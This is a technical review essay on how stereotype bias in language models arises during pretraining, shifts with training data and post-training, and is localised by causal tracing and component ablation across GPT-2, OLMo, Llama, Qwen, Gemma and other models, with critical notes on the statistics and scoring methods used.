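In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with public checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% to 58.1% in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pre-training. It was 59.7% both at the end of pre-training and after post-training.

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. To test this, they counted how often the words in each stereotype occurred within 40 words of each other in the training text, and compared that with what the words' separate frequencies would predict. The models tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly when its words were more strongly associated in the text. This correlation was consistently significant from training step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. Nobody retrained the models with those associations removed, so the result doesn't establish that the associations caused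 the preferences.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, offer a reason to expect similar timing elsewhere. They compared transformers with two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. In all three, predictions first followed the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. In parallel runs of 4,000 steps, the probabilities that models with different seeds and architectures gave to words correlated at 0.93 or higher from step 80 onwards. The study did not measure bias, but if stereotypes are largely common word associations, networks with very different internal parts should learn them at about the same stage.

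An untrained model has learned no stereotypes, so it should score about 50%, but the starting score was 46.1% overall and only 21% on the religion pairs. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so it probably favours whichever sentence has fewer tokens for its length. This makes 50% an unreliable marker of zero bias, and a move towards it is not necessarily a reduction in bias.

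### Changing the training data

To test the effect of training data, Yahia and colleagues used 25 models from DataDecide, a set of one-billion-parameter models that share an architecture and training budget but differ in training text. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 52.00% to 59.75%. Scores on StereoSet, another benchmark that compares stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, ranged from 59.35% to 63.68%.

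The table compares the results of applying the same quality filter to two collections of web text, Falcon+CC and DCLM-Baseline. The filter is a classifier that ranks documents so that developers can keep only the best.

| Documents kept | Falcon+CC, CrowS-Pairs | DCLM-Baseline, CrowS-Pairs | Falcon+CC, StereoSet | DCLM-Baseline, StereoSet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.05% | 59.15% | 61.68% | 61.92% |
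| Top 20% | 58.44% | 59.45% | 62.73% | 62.77% |
| Top 10% | 59.75% | 57.30% | 63.68% | 62.92% |

Keeping the top 10% raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 on DCLM-Baseline. Predicting from Falcon+CC alone would therefore have given the wrong direction for DCLM-Baseline. However, the reversal appears only at the 10% threshold and only on CrowS-Pairs.

It also rests on one training run per recipe. If seeds matter as much here as in the smaller Pythia models, the difference between two runs on identical data would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2). The rise of 3.70 is about twice that and may well be real, but the fall of 1.85 could easily be chance. A different filter, which kept the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline according to the FineWeb-Edu classifier, cut the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, to 52.00%, but the StereoSet score by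 only 1.95. So training data clearly can change the score, but these runs can't establish the smaller effects.

The experiments that removed a source have the same weakness, and they also have a measurement problem. Removing Reddit from the Dolma 1.7 corpus brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the two race scores in opposite directions. Both race results come from the same pair of models, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflict. If a researcher had used only one benchmark, the choice of benchmark would have determined whether Reddit appeared to increase or reduce racial bias. Removing FLAN, a collection of instruction-following examples, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance.

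Mixing corpora gave a similar split between the two benchmarks. As the share of DCLM-Baseline in a mixture with Dolma 1.7 rose from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps, the CrowS-Pairs score rose or held level at each step (56.2%, 57.7%, 58.6%, 58.6% and 59.2%). The StereoSet score moved up and down (61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%).

Sellam and colleagues' experiment with pronouns is much stronger evidence, because they repeated it across all 25 seeds. They trained each copy of BERT for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped gendered pronouns, then compared each copy with its earlier version. The average bias correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001).

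Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new copies on the swapped text from the start. The new copies averaged 0.192, against 0.256 for the copies that had received only the extra training. To test this difference, they repeatedly resampled both the seeds and the 60 test occupations, a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. The p-value was 0.132, so the difference could be chance. Resampling the seeds alone gave 0.005, which would have looked convincing, so even 25 seeds are not enough if the analysis ignores how small the test set is.

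### Adding the same stereotypes to different architectures

In *From n-gram to Attention*, Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025) did the opposite of a data ablation by adding stereotyped sentences to Wikipedia text. They trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers on the resulting text. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting what followed the previous few words in its training text. The full set of 1,000 added sentences made up at most 0.07% of the data.

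The n-gram models' scores rose by at most one point. Kabir and colleagues compared some of the small transformers with larger ones built like GPT-2, which still had only 12 to 14 million parameters.

| Stereotyped sentences added | Small transformers, CrowS-Pairs | Larger transformers, CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| A third of the set | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| The full set | 52.4% | 49.1% |

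The same addition raised the smaller models' scores by 9 points but did not raise the larger models' scores. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more robust to biased data. The larger models' scores fell by 2.2 points, which is less than the standard deviation within each of their groups (about 3 points), so the result is better treated as no clear response than as a reversal. In a further test, small models trained on 1,000 neutral and 1,000 stereotyped sentences still had low bias scores, which suggests that a model needs a lot of text before it can pick up the stereotypes.

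Some n-gram models scored as low as 26%. Ties are a likelier cause than the anti-stereotypical bias or instability that Kabir and colleagues suggest may be responsible. These models used six-word sequences, most of which would never have occurred in training, so many sentence pairs would get equal probabilities. The scoring rule counts a tie as the model not preferring the stereotype.

### Tracing the bias in four model families

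These results all describe outputs, so Yahia and colleagues used causal tracing to study the mechanism in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1B. They used StereoSet sentences about gender, race and profession. One pair describes Italy as "full of lazy people" or "full of diligent people", and its subject is "Italy", the word that names the group. A model's intact preference, before any noise is added, is the average log probability per token of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the other. They disrupted the subject with noise, averaging over ten draws, then restored the original activity at one token and layer at a time. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that came back.

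The noise reduced OLMo 2's gender preference from 0.241 to 0.145. Restoring the subject's state at the first layer recovered 70% of the loss, bringing the preference up to about 0.21.

The noise removed only 40% of the preference in this case. The rest survived even though the noise obscured which group the sentence was about. Some of the remaining preference is probably unrelated to the group, since a model may assign a higher probability to "lazy people" than to "diligent people" in general. Across the four models and three types of bias, the noise removed between 29% and 85% of the preference, and causal tracing can explain only the part that was removed.

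The next table gives the results for gender at the first layer. The last two columns show what happened when Yahia and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention-head outputs over the first three layers (four in Qwen).

| Model | Preference removed by noise | Recovered by whole state | Recovered by MLP outputs | Recovered by attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 40% | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
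| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44% | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 1B | 29% | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Restoring the whole state gives similar results across the models, but the test makes that likely, because restoring the subject's state so early removes most of the noise before it reaches later layers. The model families differ in the other two columns. In Llama and Pythia, the early MLP blocks recover most of the lost preference and attention recovers almost none. In Qwen, either one alone recovers about three quarters, much as in an OR circuit, so ablating only the MLP blocks or only the attention heads might have little effect. In OLMo 2, neither recovers much alone.

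Race and profession gave broadly the same profile within each family, so the profile seems to depend more on the model than on the type of bias. The families differ in location, but the four models could still be using the same information about the subject. The comparison also can't show what caused the differences, because the families vary in both architecture and training data. Tracing the ten Pythia seeds or the 25 data recipes would help separate these causes, but Yahia and colleagues scored only the outputs of those models.

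### What post-training leaves in place

Three of the four families have a post-trained version. Yahia and colleagues compared these families before and after post-training on three types of bias, for nine comparisons in total. Post-training changed the strength of the intact preference by between −8.9% and +14.1%. The layers at which restoration worked stayed much the same. The largest change in the normalised indirect effect, at any layer and for any of the three tokens they examined, was 0.17.

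They then patched activity between the two versions. They ran the post-trained model with noise on the subject and restored activity from the base model instead of the post-trained model's own, then did the reverse. If post-training had changed how the model encodes the subject, the other version's activity should have worked less well. At the subject in the first layer, results from the two sources of activity differed by at most 0.024 in every case, which could be chance. The curves for later layers were also similar.

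This supports the claim that post-training largely preserves the mechanism, but the test was easy to pass because the models' weights had hardly changed. The median similarity between weights before and after post-training was 0.9999 in Qwen, 0.995 in OLMo 2 and 0.987 in Llama, where 1 means that the two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. Heavier retraining, such as distilling long chains of reasoning into a model, could change more. The test also covers only the probabilities of sentences. A post-trained assistant might learn to decline a question that invites a stereotype while keeping the same preference between the two sentences about Italy.

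The OLMo 2 1B base model that users download by default cannot be the version that post-training started from, because its weight similarity with the post-trained model is almost exactly zero. Yahia and colleagues instead used the last checkpoint from mid-training, a shorter stage between pre-training and post-training. Its weights closely matched those of the post-trained model. A researcher who compared the two default downloads would have been comparing separately trained networks, and could have mistakenly attributed their differences to post-training.

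Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested separately how pretraining and finetuning affect 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. The bias scores grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data, which is evidence against instruction data being the main source of the biases. Scores also grouped more clearly by base model in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two shared instruction datasets.

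The base models in the main experiment, OLMo and T5, differ in architecture and size as well as in pre-training text, so differences between their results may not come from pre-training alone. Llama 2 and Mistral are closer to each other in design, so comparing them gives better evidence that pre-training itself matters.

Instruction tuning can still have a large effect. One of the tests measured belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects judgements of whether an argument is valid. On a scale from −1 to 1, OLMo's score for valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32 when its developers tuned it, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50 after tuning. Both base models looked almost unbiased on this test, so testing them before tuning would not have shown the size or direction of the later bias.

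## Component ablation in one or two models

Retraining can show what changes a bias score, but most research on the mechanism behind the bias intervenes on the parts of a single trained model. Vig and colleagues began this work for gender bias with GPT-2. They also tried their method on five other kinds of model, so their paper is an early test of how well such findings apply to other models.

### Direct and indirect effects in GPT-2

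Changing "nurse" to "man" in "The nurse said that" had a total effect of 92.6 on the pronoun ratio. Vig and colleagues split this effect into a part that passes through a chosen component and a part that doesn't. Let y be the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. For a single prompt,

indirect effect = y("nurse" prompt, component set to its "man" value) / y("nurse" prompt) − 1

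direct effect = y("man" prompt, component held at its "nurse" value) / y("nurse" prompt) − 1,

and the reported figures average these over many prompts. If inserting one head's "man" activity raised the "nurse" ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, that head's indirect effect would be 0.5.

They tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). Swapping "she" for "he" changes each head's attention weights, and they patched the changed weights into the model while it processed the original sentence. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. The effect was not concentrated this way in a copy with random weights, so training must have produced the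 concentration.

By contrast, about 4% of neurons were enough to match the full effect on prompts like "The nurse said that", and 57% of those were in the word embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) or the first layer. This is partly a product of the test, because Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the occupation word, and replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as typing "man".

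They also concluded that heads act mostly independently while neurons act in synergy. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of the neurons added up to 4.0, but changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Measuring effects as changes in a ratio could by itself produce a gap like this. If 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.05, their separate effects would add up to 5, but together they would multiply it by about 131, an effect of about 130. The heads' effects were far smaller, totaling about 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and small effects on a ratio nearly add up. The contrast may therefore be little evidence of how neurons and heads work.

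### The first extension to other models

Vig and colleagues wrote that their framework can capture general patterns in transformers, not just the characteristics of one model. Their results for attention heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which they tested as next-word predictors like GPT-2, support this. In both models, a few heads carried much of the effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. The models were similar in how concentrated the effect was, which is a weaker similarity than agreement on its location or on the information used.

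The neuron results agreed less across models. In GPT-2, the effect was very strong in the embeddings and then dropped sharply, but none of the five other kinds of model had this pattern. In Transformer-XL, the effect grew over the first third of the layers. Vig and colleagues had no convincing explanation for these differences.

The other three, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, are masked models, which learn to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Such models have no single obvious way to calculate the probability of a two-word continuation, so the team tried six scoring schemes. In BERT-large, the effect looked concentrated in a few heads under one scheme and spread out under another. The choice of scheme also changed which model looked more biased. Under one scheme, the total effect was 0.812 for RoBERTa-base and 0.402 for RoBERTa-large. Adding the special tokens that mark the start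 and end of a text changed these to 0.399 and 0.994. The mixed results for masked models could therefore come from the scoring rather than from the models' mechanisms.

### The same model with different heads

*Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) returns to GPT-2 small and compares three ways of finding the heads responsible for the bias. Causal mediation ranks heads by their individual indirect effects. Automated circuit discovery goes through the network's connections and discards those it can replace without changing the result. The paper's own method, DiffMask+, learns a score between 0 and 1 for each head, so that replacing the high-scoring heads changes the pronoun as much as possible and the model's other predictions as little as possible.

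Five of the top ten heads were common to all three methods. Three random sets of ten from 144 heads would share only about 0.05 heads on average (10 × (10/144)²), so chance does not explain the agreement. However, all three methods used the same occupation prompts and the same kind of replacement value. The overlap therefore shows that the search procedure mattered fairly little on those prompts, but not whether the same heads matter on other prompts.

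Most of the heads were in the last four layers, although Vig and colleagues had found the middle layers most important in the same model. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data, because the earlier experiment on heads used sentences that required the model to resolve a pronoun. The interventions also differed. Vig and colleagues replaced attention weights, while Chintam and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs at the final word.

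They then retrained selected parts of the model on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The table gives the percentage improvement over the original model, so negative numbers mean the model got worse. Each figure is an average over five seeds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Parts retrained | CrowS-Pairs (gender) | WinoBias | Occupation prompts | Perplexity |
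|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | −1.4 | +4.6 | +2.3 | −44.2 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.2 | −12.6 |
| Ten random heads | −0.2 | +1.9 | +1.3 | −17.0 |
| Ten heads from causal mediation | +3.5 | +1.4 | +1.9 | −16.6 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | +4.8 | +0.9 | +2.9 | −17.5 |

On CrowS-Pairs, retraining the chosen heads worked clearly better than retraining random ones. On WinoBias, a set of sentences about occupations and pronouns, random heads did slightly better than the chosen heads, and retraining whole layers worked best. Retraining the chosen heads also harmed general prediction about as much as retraining random heads did. Chintam and colleagues acknowledge that components behind one form of gender bias may not contribute to another, and they leave larger models to future work.

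### Edges in GPT-2 and Llama-2

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, studied edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They compared GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and a version of Llama-2 with 6.5 billion parameters. Llama-2 has about 1.6 million edges, too many to ablate one at a time, so they used a method that estimates every edge's effect from two forward runs and one backward run. Their prompts included "Afghan people are so", repeated for each of 224 nationalities, and "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", repeated for each of 320 occupations.

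They conclude that bias is localised in a few layers. The layers they list, counting from 0, are 2–6 in GPT-2 small, mainly 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 in GPT-2 large, and 0–11 and 30–31 in Llama-2. But the Llama-2 list covers 14 of the model's 32 layers, which is too many to call a few. They also had to remove the top 40% of edges in GPT-2 small and Llama-2, and the top 60% in GPT-2 large, to cut the bias score by 90%. They do not compare this with removing random edges, so general damage to the models could explain the drop.

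The score is also a poor measure of bias because it doesn't compare one group with another. It adds up the probabilities of positive words (or male words, for occupations) among the ten most likely next words. In Llama-2, 216 of the 224 nationalities got mostly positive completions, so an edge that promotes positive words after any nationality would count as a bias edge.

Chandna and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the test sentences. The most important edges changed in all three models, although the paper reports that the bias did not. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) also found that biased outputs can survive further training. It measured how strongly models linked each occupation to male or female pronouns, and the results for base and instruction-tuned versions correlated above 0.98 in both Mistral and Falcon.

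Fine-tuning on Shakespeare left little overlap between the top edges, but so did changing the prompt to "As expected, Afghan people are so" without any retraining. The list of top edges is therefore too unstable to show whether fine-tuning gave the models a new mechanism for the same bias. Yahia and colleagues compared layers rather than single edges and found that post-training left the location of the bias much the same.

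Finally, Chandna and colleagues corrupted the top 400 edges in GPT-2 small, the top 1,000 in GPT-2 large and the top 3,000 in Llama-2 (at most 1.3% of the total), and tested the models on other tasks. The table shows the percentage change in bias and in performance at judging whether sentences are grammatical.

| Prompts | GPT-2 small: bias | Grammar | GPT-2 large: bias | Grammar | Llama-2: bias | Grammar |
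|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | −36 | −23 | +9 | −3 | −9 | −2 |
| Nationality, "As expected" | −30 | −18 | −71 | −5 | −35 | 0 |
| Occupation, "did a mistake" | −22 | −1 | −3 | −6 | −29 | −6 |
| Occupation, "did a miracle" | −20 | −3 | −1 | −10 | −25 | −7 |

They describe a fundamental trade-off between removing bias and keeping other abilities, but where it applies differs between models. A researcher who studied only GPT-2 small would conclude that nationality bias is linked to grammar and that gender bias is almost separate from it. The Llama-2 results suggest the reverse. In GPT-2 large, corrupting the gender edges harmed grammar more than it reduced the bias.

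### Different biases inside one model

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether removing a stereotype also removes a model's ability to recognise demographic groups. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of names to label by race or gender, and lists of occupations to label by race, gender or education. Labelling names was the control, since a debiased model should still be able to do it.

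They used sparse autoencoders to find features and chose which to ablate in two main ways. Attribution picks the features with the most influence on the probability of the answer. Correlation picks those that tend to be active when a particular group is involved. In each case they set the top 100 features per layer to zero. Their bias score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's answers match a reference distribution and grows as they move away from it:

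KL = Σ P(c) · log(P(c) / R(c)),

where P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is the reference share. For race and gender, the reference gives every group an equal share. For education, it comes from US labour statistics.

Ablating the attribution features from the race-and-names task cut racial bias about occupations by 34.2% and name accuracy by only 2.1%. Ablating the equivalent features for gender cut gender bias by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy. But ablating the attribution features for education raised education bias by 75.5%, while ablating the correlation features lowered it by 30.7%. Before the attribution ablation, the model gave a quarter of teachers a master's degree; afterward, it gave every teacher a bachelor's. Shan and Mueller conclude that each type of bias needs its own kind of intervention.

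The scoring could account for part of this contrast. An ablation that destroys information about occupations may bring race and gender answers closer to equal shares, which is scored as less bias, but it would also push education answers away from the real statistics, which is scored as more bias. The results for individual occupations also seem to be based on very few answers. The published shares for teachers, such as 12%, 38% and 50%, match what eight answers would produce.

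Stronger evidence of differences within the model comes from a change in the prompt format, which reversed the effect of the intervention on the same type of bias. When Gemma had to write the label before the word rather than after it, every ablation of race features increased racial bias and reduced name accuracy.

Shan and Mueller also tested the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Ablating attribution features again reduced gender bias, by about 24%, but reduced racial bias by at most 3.9%. Every method increased education bias, including the correlation method that had worked in the larger model. The smaller model identified race from names only 61.8% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the larger one, so its race results are hard to interpret. They could not repeat the ablations in Llama because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores that were zero or too low to use. They expect the contrast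 between the two methods to hold more widely but say other model families still need testing.

### Does bias sit in the late layers?

Researchers often say that bias sits in a model's late layers, which are thought to handle complex concepts. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) supports this for most of the biases it covers, finding a large concentration of bias neurons in the top two layers, 31 and 32. Disability bias is an exception, with many of its neurons in layers 1–2, 7–8 and 11. Some studies build the assumption into their design. One of the debiasing methods in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) changes only the final five layers of each model, so its results can't show whether earlier layers matter.

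Other studies find bias throughout the network. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, estimated how masking each attention head would change the association between gendered words and stereotyped ones. They found biased heads in every layer of BERT and GPT-2 small. For racial bias in BERT, some of the highest scores were in the higher layers. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) lists the 200 features in GPT-2's attention heads and the 200 in its MLP outputs that responded most differently in a comparison meant to pick out stereotypes. The last four of the 12 layers contain 30% of each list, slightly less than the 33% expected from an even spread.

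Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied how models respond to writing styles more common among women, such as hedging ("maybe", "I think"). They patched activity between matched prompts in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B and found the largest effects in layers 0–7. The effects then declined gradually, from a peak of about 6.6 to 5.4 at layer 22 on their scale.

| Study | Model | What the researchers examined | Where the bias appeared |
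|---|---|---|---|
| Chintam and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Head outputs at the final word | Mostly the last four of 12 layers |
| *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* | A multilingual model | Neurons | Mostly the top two layers, except for disability |
| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2 large | Edges | Middle and last layers |
| Chandna and colleagues | Llama-2 | Edges | First 12 and last two of 32 layers |
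| Chandna and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Edges | Layers 2–6 |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Attention weights | Middle layers |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Neurons at the occupation word | Embeddings and first layer |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2 small | Estimated effect of masking heads | All layers |
| *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* | GPT-2 | Features in heads and MLP outputs | All layers |
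| Van Koevering and Field | Llama-3.2-3B | Whole-layer activity | Strongest in layers 0–7 |

Gender bias isn't consistently found in the same layers, and differences between models don't fully explain why. Studies of GPT-2 small alone have located it in early, middle and late layers. A more likely explanation is that the studies looked at different stages of the same process. The model has to read the occupation, carry the gender association to the final position, and raise the probability of "he" or "she" there. Patching at the occupation word tends to identify early layers, while patching head outputs at the final word tends to identify later ones, because the information first has to get there from the occupation word.

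"Where most of the bias is" can also mean either the layers that contain most of the important edges or the location of the highest-scoring edge. For nationality bias in GPT-2 small, most of the important edges are in layers 2–6, but the highest-scoring edge runs from the last MLP block to the output. For gender bias in that model, the highest-scoring edge runs from the input to the first MLP block, while in GPT-2 large and Llama-2 it runs from the last MLP block to the output. Studies that use one measure throughout, such as *Fairness Pruning* (2026) across three models and *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) across languages, give a fairer comparison of depth.

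### The case for studying one model

This problem came to light because both studies used GPT-2 small. If Chintam and colleagues had used Llama, readers could easily have attributed the difference from the 2020 results to the model. Working on one model lets researchers vary the prompts, the intervention and the search method while everything else stays fixed.

Studying only one or two models also leaves time to find out what the components do. Vig and colleagues examined the three most influential heads in GPT-2 small on an example sentence. One attended to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate. A survey of 20 models that reported only the number of important heads would miss this. Detailed work also takes a lot of work to repeat on other models. Choosing ten heads by the greedy method requires retesting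 the remaining heads after each choice, and feature ablation requires a good autoencoder for each model. Shan and Mueller could not find one for Llama.

One model can be enough to disprove a universal claim. GPT-2 small, for example, is sufficient to reject the idea that bias is always in late layers. Likewise, if racial stereotyping in Gemma-2-9B can fall by a third with little loss of name recognition, the two can be partly separated in at least one model. Neither result shows how common such models are.

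Sometimes people need to know about only one model. A letting agency that screens applicants with a particular open model needs to know how that model works, not whether others share its mechanism. The agency should test the exact version it uses, including any fine-tuning. This reason for studying a single model is much weaker for GPT-2 small, which matters mainly as a test bed, so papers about it depend more on their findings holding in other models. Van Koevering and Field separated their claims about one model from their broader claims. They tested the effect of writing style on outputs in four models, examined the mechanism only in Llama-3.2-3B, and warned that other models may respond differently.

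## Component ablation compared across several models

Studies of GPT-2 small disagree about where gender bias is located, largely because the researchers used different procedures. Running one procedure on several models avoids that problem, although the procedure can affect each model differently. Several teams made such comparisons in 2026, and the most detailed of their studies concerns pronouns.

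### Three ways to choose a pronoun

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep using the right pronoun for a person. A typical text introduces a technician as "they", adds a sentence about a customer who is "she", and then leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun. People almost never get this wrong, but in earlier tests one extra sentence about someone else cut models' accuracy by 34%.

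A model could fill the blank in three ways. It could link the technician to "they" while reading and retrieve that link at the blank (context binding). It could repeat the last pronoun in the text, here "she" (recency). Or it could ignore the text and use the pronoun it associates with the job, usually "he" for a technician (stereotype). Only context binding is reliably right, though the other two are sometimes right by luck.

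The team studied ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The team compared only the probabilities of the candidate pronouns. The table shows accuracy for four of the models when the text mentions another person.

| Model | All texts | Answer is "he" | Answer is "she" | Answer is "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
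| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.2% | 33.3% | 24.4% | 97.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46.0% | 98.8% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.2% | 90.5% | 34.5% | 3.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42.8% | 62.5% | 61.9% | 3.1% |

The overall scores are close, but Llama almost always gets "they" right and the other three models almost never do. A researcher who matched these models by overall accuracy could mistake this difference in outputs for a difference in internal mechanism.

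The stereotype route also reflects different pronoun preferences in different models. To define it, the team recorded which pronoun each model preferred for each of 60 occupations when the text gave none. OLMo-2-1B preferred "he" for all 60, including nurse and receptionist, so its stereotype route is a preference for "he" regardless of occupation. OLMo-2-7B preferred "she" for nearly all, and Llama-3.1-70B preferred "they" for most.

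### Looking for the three routes inside the network

When two routes lead to the same pronoun, researchers can't tell from the model's answer which one it used. Trinley and colleagues therefore built three diagnostic sets of 14,400 examples each. Every example pairs a base text with a source text. The researchers copy activity from the model's run on the source text into its run on the base text. In the source text, two of the three routes lead to one pronoun and the third leads to another.

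One source text, for instance, introduces the technician as "she" and mentions nobody else. Binding and recency both give "she", while stereotype gives "he". If copying part of the source's activity makes the model answer "he", that part carries the stereotype. The published examples for the other two sets are harder to follow because their source texts also mention only the technician, yet the labels give recency and binding different pronouns.

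Copying the whole residual stream would transfer everything at once. The team instead used distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of the stream that carries one concept. Such a part need not match any single neuron. If the sum of two neurons' activity encodes the pronoun, copying either neuron transfers only some of the information, but after a 45-degree rotation one axis carries all of it. The method learns a rotation R of the whole stream, swaps some of the rotated axes and rotates back:

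new state = R⁻¹(unswapped axes of R·base + swapped axes of R·source).

The version used here also learns how many axes to swap. Its score is the share of examples in which the swap produces the pronoun that the hypothesised route predicts.

The team ran the full search on six models and found axes for all three routes in each, with best scores between 0.60 and 1.00. The strongest route varied by model. Binding scored highest in OLMo-2-7B, with 0.94 against 0.67 for stereotype and 0.64 for recency, while stereotype scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-13B.

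The results were more consistent when the team froze the axes learned for each route and tested them on all three diagnostic sets. In all six models, the recency axes did better than the binding and stereotype axes on the set where binding and stereotype agree, and worse than both on the set where binding and recency agree. The binding and stereotype axes tended to succeed and fail together. Recency therefore seems to be separate from the other two routes in four model families.

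This result shows that the axes are sufficient to change the answer, but not that they are necessary. The study is also poor evidence about where the axes are located, because its tables are inconsistent. For OLMo-2-7B, one table lists binding, stereotype and recency at layers 14, 14 and 16, and another lists them at layers 8, 6 and 0.

### One formula for ten models

To see how the routes combine, Trinley and colleagues fitted a small formula to each of the ten models. Let g, r and s be the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict for a text. Each candidate pronoun a gets the score

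score(a) = w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s],

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The binding weight is a single number, while the other two weights depend on the pronoun, which makes seven weights per model. The formula then converts the scores into probabilities. If binding predicts "they" with weight 1, recency "she" with weight 2 and stereotype "he" with weight 1, the probabilities are about 21%, 58% and 21%.

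The predictions' similarity to the models' actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper says this explains 91–99.5% of model behaviour, but the measure compares probability distributions and does not count correctly predicted answers. Inaccurate predictions can also score high. If a model's true probabilities were 80%, 10% and 10%, a formula that always gave each pronoun a third would still score about 0.83.

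In seven of the ten models, leaving out both recency and stereotype lowered the similarity by 0.05 to 0.22. Leaving out binding changed it by at most 0.024, and in OLMo-2-13B the similarity rose from 0.953 to 0.975. The formula without binding is the full formula with w_G set to zero, so a perfectly fitted full formula could not do worse on the same data. Its similarity must be 0.022 lower because of imperfect fitting or testing on other data, and differences of that size between models mean little.

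The low weight on binding also conflicts with some of the models' ordinary answers. When a second person is present, Gemma-2-9B gets 81.1% of the "they" texts right. Neither shortcut can produce "they", because the model's stereotypes are all "he" or "she" and the other person has a different pronoun. The conflict possibly arises because the team fitted the formula to runs into which they had copied activity from another text, so it may describe those runs better than normal ones.

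### Removing the copying heads

The team then looked for attention heads that carry the pronoun to the blank. They built on *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which reported two kinds of copying head. Token-level heads copy exact pieces of text, and concept-level heads copy whole words as units of meaning. When Feucht's team ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

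Trinley and colleagues expected binding and stereotype to depend on concept-level copying and recency to depend on token-level copying. Their reason for grouping the first two was that both tie a pronoun to an occupation. For each kind of copying, they used activation patching on 50 texts to find the heads, then set those heads' outputs to zero at the final position in 50 other texts.

| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
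|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

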